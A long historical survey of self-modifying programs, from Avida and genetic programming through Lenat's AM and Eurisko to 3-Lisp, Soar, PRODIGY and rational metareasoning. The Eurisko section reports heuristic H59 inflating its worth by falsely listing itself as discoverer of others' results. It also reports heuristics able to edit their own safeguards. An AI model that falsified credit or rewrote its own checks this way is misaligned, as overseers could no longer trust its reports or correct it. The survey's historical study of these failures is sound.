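The programs gained energy, which they used to run instructions, by computing any of nine logical functions on strings of 32 bits. The hardest was EQU, which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ, so that 1100 and 1010 give 1001. The only logical instruction was nand, which outputs a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise, and computing EQU requires at least five nand instructions. The simplest functions doubled a program's energy, while EQU multiplied it by 32. Each population began with 3,600 copies of a program that could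 replicate but could not compute any of the nine functions.

| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

No particular simpler function was necessary for EQU to evolve, but EQU never evolved when none of them was rewarded. Populations rewarded only for EQU tested more distinct programs on average than those also rewarded for simpler functions (21.5 million against 12.2 million), so a lack of trials doesn't explain the failure. Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had rigged the experiment, and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps. The result means that somebody has to supply those steps in order to evolve a program for a purpose.

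In one population, the researchers traced all the changes that led to EQU. It first appeared after 111 steps, 18 of which had reduced fitness. The step immediately before EQU appeared removed the program's ability to compute NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. When the researchers reversed that mutation in the first program that could compute EQU, the program lost that ability. An acceptance rule that kept only immediate improvements, such as the monthly routine in the weather program, would have rejected the mutation. In Avida, a less fit program can survive for a while, and this one survived long enough to produce a descendant that could compute EQU.

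### Genetic programming

Unlike Avida, where rewards only supplement self-replication, genetic programming does not use self-replication. A separate routine scores programs on a task people choose, copies the better ones and recombines their parts. Nichael Cramer published an early version in 1985 that evolved small programs to multiply two numbers. John Koza developed the method further with programs in Lisp, a language in which every program has the form of a tree.

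Suppose the task is to find a formula that gives 2, 6 and 12 when x is 1, 2 and 3. One candidate, x·x + 3, has a total error of 3. Another, 2·x − 5, has a total error of 23. The routine picks a branch from each tree and swaps them, here the 3 in the first formula and the x in the second. The offspring are x·x + x, which fits all three values, and 2·3 − 5, which has a total error of 17 and probably won't be selected to produce offspring.

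Friedberg's machine changed and scored single instructions. Genetic programming swaps branches between programs, which can move a group of instructions that already work together or just as easily break one up. The scoring and swapping routines stay as the programmer wrote them unless genetic programming is applied to itself, as Schmidhuber later proposed. The programs cannot influence what counts as success, which is the restriction Ray wanted to avoid.

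### Replicators from random code

Von Neumann and Ray both began with hand-designed replicators. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits Koza with showing that random search can find self-replicating Lisp programs. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) found that replicators can also arise as random programs rewrite one another, without a fitness function.

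The simulation starts with a "soup" of 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are active instructions, which move two pointers, add or subtract one, copy a byte from one pointer to the other, or form loops. In each round, or epoch, the simulation joins programs in random pairs, runs each pair as one program that can overwrite itself, and then separates the halves. In 40% of 1,000 runs, replicators took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. One of them copied itself backwards, which worked because its code was a palindrome.

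Replicators present from the start probably explain few of the takeovers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran 1,000 new soups for only 128 epochs, and replicators took over in three. Because a replicator can die out before it spreads, they also planted a handwritten one in otherwise random soups, and it took over in 22% of them. If other replicators do about as well, roughly 14 of the 1,000 soups had one at or near the start, far too few to account for the 40% takeover rate. Mutation wasn't necessary either, since about half of the long runs with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings still produced a takeover. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs modify themselves and one another.

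A follow-up, *BFF* (2026), thanks Vassilis Papadopoulos for pointing out how quickly randomness finds self-replicators, which affects how much of the effect can be attributed to self-modification. The choice of language also matters. In a variant of Forth where a replicator needs only one byte, replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, the shortest replicator the researchers could write took 60 bytes, and none arose by itself. None arose in a modified version that allowed a 25-byte replicator either.

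### Survival as an acceptance rule

In Tierra and the random soups, any part of a program may change. The changes come from chance and from other programs, and the acceptance rule is survival. No program has to predict the effect of a change or contain a model of itself. Because the acceptance rule isn't written in any program's code, no self-modification can replace it with a weaker one, as one could in the fully rewritable weather program.

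The drawback of selecting for survival is that it favors programs that copy themselves, whether or not they can do anything else. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe an earlier system by Walter Fontana, in which functions act on one another to produce new ones. The whole population often converged on the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and so reproduces itself when applied to itself. Fontana had to forbid it in some experiments. In another system, Coreworld, two-instruction replicators often took over, while a more complex one that the researchers planted died out because of copying errors. Tierra's 22-instruction program is a much better replicator than its ancestor, but it can't solve any problem that the ancestor couldn't.

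Growth in complexity also tends to level off. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call Tierra's dynamics "limited but interesting", and in some of their own runs very short replicators hardly changed once they had appeared. In Avida, a program that computes all nine rewarded functions has no further functions to be rewarded for. Ray was more optimistic. He thought that evolving machine code should be able to reach any level of complexity, because instruction sets like Tierra's can express any computation. But even if a language can express a complex program, evolution may not find it, and the program may not survive.

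Researchers who study open-ended evolution, in which systems keep producing new kinds of things, regard this levelling off as a fault of particular systems that better designs could correct. Tim Taylor, one of the translators of Barricelli's paper, has argued that evolution needs more than reproduction with variation. In his account, the medium must also allow practically unlimited kinds of individuals and interactions, individuals must be able to have more complex offspring, mutations must lead from one workable design to another, and something must keep driving change. Parasites drove change in Tierra for a time, because every new defence created an opening for a new attack.

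Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search selects programs for behaving differently from earlier ones and ignores progress towards a goal. POET, which they built with Rui Wang and Jeff Clune in 2019, evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated walkers that cross them. It keeps a new course only if the course is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it tries out walkers from one course on others. POET thus produces its own intermediate steps, which the experimenters had to supply in Avida. But its courses contain only a few kinds of obstacle, such as gaps and stumps, which limits what a walker can learn.

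## AM and Eurisko, programs that search for new heuristics

In Tierra and Avida, changes occur at random and selection then determines which ones survive. Douglas Lenat, who came to Stanford University as a doctoral student in 1972, wanted a program that tries a change only when there is a reason to. In an early attempt, Beings, about a hundred simulated experts wrote a program together. They could write only the program he had in mind, because he had given each expert only the facts it needed for that job. In *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), he explains that it is too easy to reach a goal you know in advance. He therefore chose a task with no fixed goal, mathematical research. He would write down the useful knowledge in advance, start the program and see what it did.

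### Slots, tasks and reasons

Lenat's doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976), describes the resulting program. AM starts with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union and equality, but has no concept of numbers or proof. Each concept is a frame, a data structure with named slots. The 25 kinds of slot include definitions, examples, generalizations and worth, a number that rates the concept. Most slots are empty at first. AM does nothing but choose a slot and try to fill or check it, but this often produces a new concept with empty slots of its own.

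A few hundred concepts have roughly 4,000 empty slots between them, and working on one slot takes ten or twenty seconds of computing time, so AM has to choose which to work on. It keeps an agenda, a list of tasks with the reasons for each and a priority calculated from those reasons. AM carries out the highest-priority task and then returns to the list. If several heuristics propose the same task for different reasons, its priority goes up.

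The thesis gives 250 heuristics in its overview and lists 242 in an appendix. They fill slots, create concepts and add tasks to the agenda. One has AM consider generalizing any concept found to have very few examples, because a less restrictive concept might be more interesting. This heuristic helped lead AM to numbers. AM looked for pairs of equal sets, found hardly any and loosened the definition of equality. The new relation holds between any two sets of the same size, and a number is what all sets of the same size have in common.

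### From divisors to primes

AM defined the natural numbers in its 44th task and multiplication in its 57th. One of its heuristics was to study the inverse of any interesting function, and inverting multiplication leads to the divisors of a number. The next three tasks led to the primes.

- **Task 65.** AM looked for examples of divisors, because it had none yet and because multiplication had become interesting. It found 26, such as 1, 2, 3 and 6 for the number 6.
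- **Task 66.** A heuristic recommends looking at extreme cases, so AM searched for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors and only the number 1 with one. It found 24 numbers with two divisors but saw no pattern in them. It also found 11 with three. AM picked one of these, 49, and checked which other concepts it belonged to. The number 49 is odd and a perfect square. When AM tested both properties on the other ten numbers, only the second held for all of them.
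- **Task 67.** AM took the square roots of the numbers with three divisors and found that each root had exactly two. The converse also held in every case it tried. AM put the probability of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the interest rating of numbers with two divisors from 100 to 600.

The user then told AM to call these numbers primes.

The pattern is a theorem, since a number with exactly three divisors must be the square of a prime p, with divisors 1, p and p². AM could not prove it and relied on examples. It also used examples to arrive at two famous statements. The first is that every number above 1 is the product of exactly one collection of primes, and the second is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM predicted that the first would be useful and that the second would be "cute but useless". These predictions came from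 a rule rather than mathematical taste. When AM created the concept of primes from divisors, a heuristic attached a note that conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division would probably be useful. The note did not cover Goldbach's conjecture, which is about addition.

Lenat thought that AM's apparent intelligence came mainly from the order of the tasks on its agenda. In one experiment, he had AM alternate between the best task and a random one. This only halved its speed, but AM no longer looked like a rational researcher to a person watching it.

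### Why AM ran dry

AM grew to about 300 concepts before it ran out of time and memory, but the quality of its work had already declined. Lenat told Johnson that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after about 200 discoveries. AM began to define things such as numbers that are both odd and even. It also never mastered remainders, greatest common divisors or exponentiation, and according to the thesis this is why it got no further in number theory.

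Lenat had written the heuristics for sets, and he concluded that they were poor guides to arithmetic. The thesis *Overview* (Lenat, 1976) describes heuristics as often "merely compiled hindsight". A rule about what tends to work with primes has to come from experience with primes, and AM had difficulty turning its experience into new rules. In Good's terms, AM did little learning of type II. Lenat tested his diagnosis by adding some heuristics himself, and the share of good concepts rose slightly.

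### Heuristics that edit heuristics

The remedy seemed obvious to Lenat. If AM could discover concepts, it should also be able to discover heuristics if they were stored as concepts. He began work on this idea in 1976, and *EURISKO* (Lenat) described the resulting program in 1983.

Each heuristic in Eurisko has several slots. One holds a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant to the current task, another holds a slower, more careful test, and others hold the actions it takes. Further slots record how long it runs and how often it succeeds. Because heuristics are stored this way, one that generalizes or combines concepts can do the same to other heuristics, or to itself.

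Worth values range from 0 to 1,000 and change with results. In a war game that Eurisko worked on, one concept represented a weapon called the energy gun. Its worth started at 500 and fell to 100, because simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to be immune to it. A separate value for the concept's usefulness to Eurisko's own research fell from 500 to 400 after attempts to draw analogies with other weapons produced nothing useful. Eurisko also concluded that a weapon that can't hit anything at one range is probably not worth buying in large numbers. Lenat thought this was a good rule, although that weakness wasn't the main reason the energy guns had failed.

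Lenat describes one such edit, to a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and a second heuristic was to try generalizing any operation with such a record, so Eurisko put a task on its agenda to generalize H12. When Eurisko reached that task, a third heuristic made a copy of H12, called H12′, in which OR replaced the AND that joined the conditions of the quick test.

Suppose the quick test has two independent conditions, one true for 10% of tasks and the other for 20%. The original heuristic needs both, which are true together for 2% of tasks, while the copy needs only one, which is true for 28%. The copy would pass the quick test 14 times as often, and each time Eurisko would have to run the slower test as well. H12′ did pass its quick test much more often, but that test took about as long to run, and H12′ was never truly relevant more often than the original, so Eurisko deleted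 it.

Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One forbade replacing AND with OR in a condition of a heuristic, another forbade generalizing the quick test, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were likely to be wrong or too extreme, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent. Here the program improved its method of improving its heuristics, though only by adding a warning against one kind of edit.

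Lenat also stored the control loop, which picks topics, tasks and heuristics, as concepts that Eurisko could edit. Eurisko's attempts to edit the loop always led to bugs, which Lenat blamed partly on the program's poor command of programming.

### The Traveller contests

Eurisko's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction war game with more than a hundred pages of rules. In the game's Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player designs a fleet of up to about 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship has about 50 features. With ten options for each feature, there would be 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship, far too many to try one by one.

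Lenat added 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated battles between versions of it and looked for rules that would have favoured the winner. The changes were random at first, but the rules it extracted soon guided them. One rule was to choose nearly extreme values.

Eurisko's fleet for the 1981 tournament had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about twenty fast ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost about 5. By the end of the fourth exchange, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet also included a tiny, very agile ship that ordinary weapons couldn't hit. Eurisko had found this design by accident, when a lifeboat survived round after round in a simulated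 battle. The fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100 and a crew of 82 fell to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit removed only one person and left enough crew to run the ship. Lenat accepted that little of this would apply to real naval design. He wanted to win, and he thought Eurisko's lack of common sense helped, because most players relied on analogies with real warfare.

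The organizers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of these designs illegal or useless. Eurisko won again with a fleet of mostly fast, unarmoured ships. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules came out only about a week before the tournament, too late for Eurisko to have produced a winning fleet from scratch. But its more general heuristics still applied, including the one about nearly extreme values. This second win is the best evidence that Eurisko had learned something it could reuse. Lenat says the organizers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he withdrew.

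It is hard to say how much of this was Eurisko's own work. Lenat reviewed the results after about every 12 hours of machine time, removed heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and said that neither could have won alone. According to Lenat, Eurisko produced all the unusual designs, but he saw value in some that it had failed to recognize, and he caught errors that would have wasted a great deal of its time. Eurisko's acceptance rule in these runs therefore combined simulated battles with Lenat's judgement.

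### Chips, mathematics and its own code

Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that Eurisko also found some new designs and design rules for three-dimensional microchips. It assembled a device, worked out what the device would do and checked whether the result was useful. At first it combined basic materials and electric fields, and quickly rediscovered the diode and a standard transistor. Gibbons, the team's chip expert, thought this was too low a level to work at, so the team switched to the paths that current takes through a device.

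A heuristic that favours symmetry then led to a small device that computes two logical functions at once, NAND and OR. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took roughly ten times the 1,300 hours of computing spent on Traveller. Not every find was practical. Johnson quotes Lenat as saying that one memory cell design would work best on the surface of a Möbius strip, a twisted loop with only one side.

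Eurisko also returned to AM's field, mathematics. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics. One came from its work with multiplication, which is quick, and factoring, which is slow. Under this heuristic, if a program is going to use an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. But Eurisko found none of the powerful heuristics Lenat had hoped for in set theory or number theory. AM had lacked such heuristics when it stopped making discoveries, so in mathematics Eurisko had not solved the problem that led to its creation. The modest yield matters in the debate on rapid self-improvement, where writers have used Eurisko as a test case.

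Lenat also gave Eurisko concepts for common functions of Lisp, the language he wrote it in, including EQUAL and EQ. EQUAL tests whether two structures have the same contents, while the faster EQ tests whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko found that EQ is a stricter form of EQUAL and began replacing one with the other in its own code. Most of the replacements were useless or introduced bugs, but a few were improvements. Its experiments also exposed a fault in the Lisp system that made EQUAL unnecessarily slow when both inputs were the same object.

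### The heuristic that claimed credit

One of Eurisko's first new heuristics, H59, soon reached a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what it was doing so well. After watching it, he found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the conjecture's list of discoverers. Eurisko raised a heuristic's worth when its discoveries did well, so H59 gained from other heuristics' work without finding anything itself.

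H59 falsified the records that the scoring rule used without changing the rule, whereas the weather program's harmful rewrite replaced the test itself. Later systems have gamed their tests in other ways.

Safeguards were difficult to add because the heuristics could change any of Eurisko's code, including the safeguards. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. This gave up part of the original plan, in which the program could edit everything, including its control loop. It also meant that only the programmer could correct the meta-level if it evaluated heuristics badly.

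Another heuristic, which Eurisko had created itself, directed the program to delete all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. That heuristic happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted.

### Why small edits worked

In a critique also titled *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance, and that such work gives other researchers no stable base to build on. One difficulty was that Lenat's thesis did not match the program. The thesis lists 242 separate heuristics and describes a simple control loop. Lenat conceded that the code often merged several heuristics into one, leaving about 150, some of them very big. He maintained that the loop was as simple as the thesis claimed, but admitted that he had not described the heuristics in enough detail.

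The missing detail matters because Lenat wanted to show that a fairly small set of general heuristics could guide discovery. He said he had thought it unfair to include heuristics useful in only one situation. But if important steps depended on code that the thesis didn't describe, a reader couldn't tell whether AM had found the primes by using general rules or because Lenat had, perhaps unintentionally, written the program to reach them. He replied that the undescribed code dealt with writing and testing small Lisp programs and contained nothing specific to mathematics. He also called this code a basic source of AM's power.

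That point is central to the explanation that Lenat and Brown (1983) gave in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. In AM, the definition of a concept was a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example. The definition of a set of sets amounted to this:

s is a set, and every element of s is a set

To generalize the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list":

s is a list, and every element of s is a list

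The result is a meaningful concept, and AM needed no mathematical insight to produce it. Lenat wrote in his paper on Eurisko that AM was exploring small Lisp programs, not mathematical concepts as such. It did well because many useful mathematical ideas have short definitions in Lisp, and a small edit to one of these definitions often produces another useful one.

AM may also have stopped making discoveries because its definitions grew too long. As it built new concepts out of older ones, the definitions went from a couple of lines to half a page, and small edits no longer produced anything useful. More heuristics might have helped AM choose better edits, but a language that made the definitions short again might also have helped.

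The problem was worse for heuristics. In early versions of Eurisko, each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and one for its actions, and the code in a slot could run to more than a page. Edits to this code almost always made the heuristic useless or harmful. Friedberg had met the same difficulty with his machine, and Ray later designed Tierra's instructions to reduce it.

Lenat solved this by splitting the code into more slots. When he saw that many heuristics printed something as their last step, he created a slot for final printing and moved that code into it. He repeated this for other kinds of condition and action until the two original slots had disappeared. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and each slot held only one kind of code. Replacing AND with OR in a short test produces another test that can run, though it may be a bad one, as with H12. Small edits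 again often led to useful heuristics.

Eurisko helped with this work by adding slots of its own. When its chip designs had dozens or hundreds of parts, for example, it replaced the single slot for parts with separate ones for gates, wires and other components. On average, it defined one new kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

Lenat and Brown's explanation accounts for AM's early success, its later decline and Eurisko's slow start. Lenat admitted that it was circular to explain these cases with conclusions he had drawn from them, and said that only new tasks could test such conclusions. If the explanation is right, much of Eurisko's ability came from a language that Lenat had spent six years developing. Eurisko could extend this language, but it did not create the original match between language and subject that made its edits useful.

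Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, wrote that AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines but that no generation of automated mathematicians had followed. He also credited Lenat with trying to explain his program's problems, which was unusual in AI research at the time. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed.

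### The recovered code

For decades, such studies would have been difficult because the programs were not publicly available and Lenat said he had kept no copies. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* (White_Flame) describes how a programmer found the code in November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death. In his thesis, Lenat had named the files that contain AM and invited readers to "steal" the program. White_Flame searched for those file names and found the files in SAILDART, an online archive of files from Stanford's AI laboratory, along with those for Eurisko and Traveller. A password had protected Lenat's files while he was alive.

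Another programmer, seveno4, then got Eurisko to run "with almost no changes" in Medley, a version of the Lisp system Interlisp, and published the code with instructions for starting it in the *EURISKO* repository. This confirms that Lenat's papers were based on a substantial, working program, and researchers can now check how its heuristics and worth values work in practice.

The recovered files don't establish how much AM and Eurisko could discover by themselves. *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977* (white-flame) says that one of AM's main files is much newer than the others, so the set may not match the program in the thesis. Running Eurisko again doesn't reproduce the work that led to the Traveller victories, because throughout those runs Lenat was choosing which heuristics to keep. A fair test would run Eurisko on Traveller from the same starting fleet, with nobody removing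 or rewarding heuristics, and check whether it still finds a fleet that beats the twenty large ships.

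## Programs that reason about their own reasoning

Eurisko could edit its own control loop, but its edits always led to bugs. During the same years, other researchers looked for more orderly ways to give a program access to its own workings. Some wanted the program to choose better which knowledge to use, and others wanted it to learn from its own problem solving or decide when to stop reasoning.

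### Rules about which rules to use

MYCIN, a medical program from Stanford, diagnosed infections with rules that doctors had helped to write. It answered a question by trying every relevant rule. Davis (1980), in *Meta-Rules*, warns that this stops working when a program has hundreds of rules for the same question. His program TEIRESIAS, built around MYCIN, therefore used meta-rules, which are rules about which rules to try.

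Davis moved his examples from medicine to the stock market to make them easier to follow. An ordinary rule recommends shares in a certain power company if the investment is long-term, the client wants low risk and a recession is coming. If the leading economic indicators have been rising for months, a meta-rule concludes, with a strength of 0.7 out of 1, that any rule that mentions a coming recession is unlikely to be useful. TEIRESIAS then moves those rules towards the end of the list. It deletes a rule only if a meta-rule concludes with certainty that the rule is useless.

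The meta-rule only delays the lengthy check for a recession until the program has tried more promising rules. Adding "the indicators have not been rising" to the conditions of the power-company rule would instead prevent that rule from ever applying while the indicators were rising, even if a recession was coming.

TEIRESIAS finds the rules that mention a recession by reading their code. Each function that can appear in a rule's condition has a template that shows where to find the property it tests. A meta-rule therefore doesn't need a list of rule names, and it also covers rules that people add later. Meta-rules have the same form as ordinary rules and run on the same machinery, so a programmer can write meta-rules about meta-rules.

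Davis found no examples of these higher-level rules, though he hadn't looked very hard. He wrote only about a dozen meta-rules. MYCIN was still small enough to try every rule, and he admitted that his mechanism was something like "a solution looking for a problem". The meta-rules affected only which existing rules MYCIN tried on a question and in what order, and people still wrote the rules at both levels.

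### Proving a shortcut in FOL

Richard Weyhrauch's FOL, also from Stanford, was a program for building and checking proofs. It could hold both a theory about some subject, such as numbers (the object theory), and a meta-theory about the object theory's formulas and proofs. FOL used reflection principles to move between the two. If the meta-theory proved that a formula was provable in the object theory, FOL could assert the formula there without writing out its proof.

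A small case from logic shows what this can save. Take formulas that contain only letters and "if and only if", written ↔, such as

(p ↔ q) ↔ (q ↔ p)

A formula of this kind is false exactly when an odd number of its letters, counting repetitions, stand for false statements. If every letter appears an even number of times, the formula is always true. A program that checks a formula with 20 different letters by trying every combination of true and false must go through more than a million cases. If it has proved the general fact in its meta-theory, it only has to count how many times each letter appears. FOL could also link terms in the meta-theory to procedures in the computer, so ordinary code could do the counting.

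As long as the meta-theory is right about what the object theory can prove, this step produces nothing that the object theory couldn't have proved at greater length. Adding the axiom "if this formula is provable, it is true" for every formula would be a much bigger step. When the formula is a contradiction, the axiom amounts to a statement that the system is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, discussed later in connection with trust in a successor, extends the restriction to other formulas.

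FOL could thus adopt new methods of reasoning with a proof that they were safe, but such a proof does not show that a shortcut will save time. *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, a later survey, questions the common assumption that theorem provers need reflection in practice. A programmer can often write a procedure that produces the long proof from the basic rules instead, and a computer may work through that proof quickly enough.

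### 3-Lisp and the tower of interpreters

An interpreter is a program that runs other programs by reading their text and carrying out the instructions in it. Lisp programmers had long been able to write an interpreter for Lisp in Lisp. But this gave a program only a model of how Lisp works, and changing the model had no effect on the interpreter running the program.

Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages*, required that a program be able to stop at any point and obtain a full description of the state of its own computation. The program must also be able to change that description and continue from the changed state. The code that does this must itself be open to inspection and change in the same way.

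His language 3-Lisp does this with reflective procedures. When a program calls one, the procedure receives three things from the interpreter:

- the expression it was called on, which the interpreter has not yet worked out
- the environment, which records the current values of the variables
- the continuation, which represents everything that remains to be done with the result

Suppose v is 5 and a program contains the line `(+ 3 (DEBUG v))`. In slightly simplified notation, DEBUG could look like this:

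```
(define DEBUG
  (lambda reflect [[arg] env cont]
    (normalise arg (rebind 'v 8 env) cont)))
```

The word "reflect" makes 3-Lisp run the body of DEBUG one level up, as part of the interpreter. There, `arg` is the expression v, `env` records that v is 5, and `cont` amounts to "add this to 3 and continue". DEBUG makes an environment in which v is 8 and passes it, along with `arg` and `cont`, to `normalise`, the interpreter's main procedure. The program then continues one level down and gets 11 instead of 8. If DEBUG discarded `cont`, the addition would never happen.

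Programmers can use the same mechanism to extend the language. An ordinary procedure receives its inputs already evaluated, so it can't serve as IF, which must evaluate only one of its two branches. *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages* (des Rivières, 1983) shows that IF can be a reflective procedure in 3-Lisp, one that evaluates the condition first and then only the branch it needs.

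The 3-Lisp interpreter is itself a 3-Lisp program, so another copy of the interpreter has to run it. The user's program is at level 0, its interpreter is at level 1, the interpreter running that one is at level 2, and so on without end. A reflective procedure called from inside DEBUG would run at level 2.

No computer can run infinitely many interpreters, but a 3-Lisp program needs only a finite number of them. Des Rivières calls a level boring if it processes only the interpreter's own standard code, because its behaviour is then known in advance. For an ordinary program, every level above the first is boring, so a conventional interpreter can do the work of the whole tower. A program that calls DEBUG needs one real copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter between it and the conventional interpreter, and a program that reflects to level 2 needs two. The computer can start with no copies and restart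 with one more whenever the program turns out to need another level. This is slow, so des Rivières then looked for a faster method that shifts between levels while the program runs.

Smith's tower prompted much further work. Wand and Friedman's *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed* (1988) explains the tower without using reflection. Bawden's *Reification without Evaluation* (2004) argues that such systems are easier to build than they seem.

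### Soar turns search into rules

In 3-Lisp, the programmer decides when a program should examine itself. Soar, which John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed in the early 1980s, does so whenever it gets stuck. Soar solves problems by repeatedly using its rules to choose what to do next. If the rules don't settle the choice, which is called an impasse, Soar makes resolving it a new goal and works on that goal with the same methods it uses for any other problem.

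Suppose Soar is playing tic-tac-toe, and its opponent has two marks in a line with the third square empty. If Soar has no rule for this position, it can try the possible moves in its internal model of the game. It finds that the opponent wins next turn unless Soar takes the third square, so it chooses that move.

A mechanism called chunking then turns this result into a new rule. It traces which facts about the original position led to the result and makes them the rule's conditions. Here those facts are the two marks and the empty square, so the rule is to take the empty square whenever the opponent has marked the other two in its line. The rule ignores the rest of the board because it played no part in the result. In the next position of this kind, the rule applies at once and there is no impasse.

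In *Towards Chunking as a General Learning Mechanism* (1984), Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell tested this on tic-tac-toe, the Eight Puzzle (sliding numbered tiles around a frame), and part of a program that configured computers. Soar improved with practice, and what it learned in one situation also helped in others. In *Chunking in Soar* (1985), they showed that Soar could also learn macro-operators, which are fixed sequences of moves that it can use as a single step.

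Soar can reach an impasse over how to choose a move as well as over what a move does, so chunking can improve its strategy as well as its knowledge of the task. But chunking itself and the procedure that detects impasses stay the same. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes other ways to learn that people added in later versions, including reinforcement learning and a memory for past episodes.

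Chunking also does not test whether a new rule is worth keeping. A rule based on sound reasoning saves Soar from repeating that reasoning, so it seems the rule can only help.

### When learned rules cost more than they save

Steven Minton worked on PRODIGY, a planning program at Carnegie Mellon University that learned from its own successes and failures. PRODIGY examined a solved problem, worked out why a choice had been right or wrong, and turned the explanation into a rule for making such choices. Minton found that these rules could all be correct and still make the program slower.

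The reason is that a program has to check a rule's conditions every time the rule might apply, including all the times when it turns out not to. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, state the requirement: the total benefit of applying a rule must exceed the total cost of checking whether it applies. Minton's remedy was to estimate this for each rule:

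utility = (average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies) − average cost of checking it

Suppose PRODIGY takes 2 milliseconds to check a rule. The rule applies in one case out of ten, and when it applies it saves 15 milliseconds of search. Each check therefore saves 1.5 milliseconds on average but takes 2, so the program loses half a second over 1,000 checks. If PRODIGY can simplify the rule's conditions so that checking takes only 1 millisecond, the rule saves half a second over the same number of checks.

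PRODIGY used its training problems to estimate how much time each rule saved, how long its conditions took to match and how often it applied, and discarded rules whose utility was negative. It also tried to simplify a rule's conditions before evaluating it. Soar also learned rules that could slow it down, and its developers came to call the worst of these "expensive chunks".

These estimates give PRODIGY an acceptance rule that Soar lacked. Its reliability depends on the training problems, since a rule that applies often in training may rarely apply later. The value of a rule also depends on the other rules, which scoring each rule separately doesn't capture. If two rules prevent the same wasted search, the program can drop either one without loss, but dropping both brings the search back.

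### Deciding whether to think longer

Checking a rule is one use of computing time among many. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, at the University of California, Berkeley, treated every step of reasoning as an action with a cost and a possible benefit. A program should take the step only if it expects to gain more from a better decision than it loses through the delay. The net gain is the value of computation:

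value of computation = expected utility of the action chosen after thinking − expected utility of the action it would choose now − cost of the time

A delivery robot might have to choose between a corridor and a courtyard. The corridor is worth 10 points, and the robot assigns equal probability to the courtyard being worth 4 or 14. Its map contains enough information to determine which, but the robot has not yet done the calculation. If it acts now, it takes the corridor, because the courtyard averages only 9. If it does the calculation first, half the time it finds that the courtyard is worth 14 and goes that way, and half the time it takes the corridor for 10. The average is then 12, a gain of 2 points over acting immediately.

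If each second of delay costs half a point and the calculation takes two seconds, the value of computation is 2 − 1 = 1, and the robot should do the calculation. If the calculation takes six seconds, the value is 2 − 3 = −1, and the robot should go without calculating.

If the courtyard is instead worth either 4 or 9, the robot is just as uncertain as before, but it will take the corridor whatever it finds out, so even a very short calculation is a waste. In *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book, Liu (1999) gives these as the two cases in which a program shouldn't compute: when the loss from delay exceeds the gain, and when the result can't change what the program does. Liu also links the approach to Good, who used the term "dynamic" for probabilities that change through thinking, without new evidence.

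However, working out the value of a computation is itself a computation that takes time. The robot might need to decide whether that computation is worth doing, and then whether making that decision is worth the time. As with the weather program's monthly and yearly routines, the series has to end at a step that the program runs without first evaluating whether to run it. Even without this regress, choosing computations optimally is impractical because the best next step depends on all the steps that might follow it.

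Russell and Wefald therefore used approximations, such as estimating the value of one calculation as if the program would act immediately afterwards. This is quick but can make a program stop calculating too early. Suppose the courtyard's value is the sum of two parts, each equally likely to be 0 or 6, and each calculation reveals one part. After one good result, the courtyard is worth 9 on average, still less than the corridor's 10. One calculation can't change the decision, so the robot doesn't calculate at all. But both parts are 6 one time in four, making the courtyard worth 12. Knowing both parts is therefore worth half a point on average, and the robot should start calculating if it can do so quickly enough.

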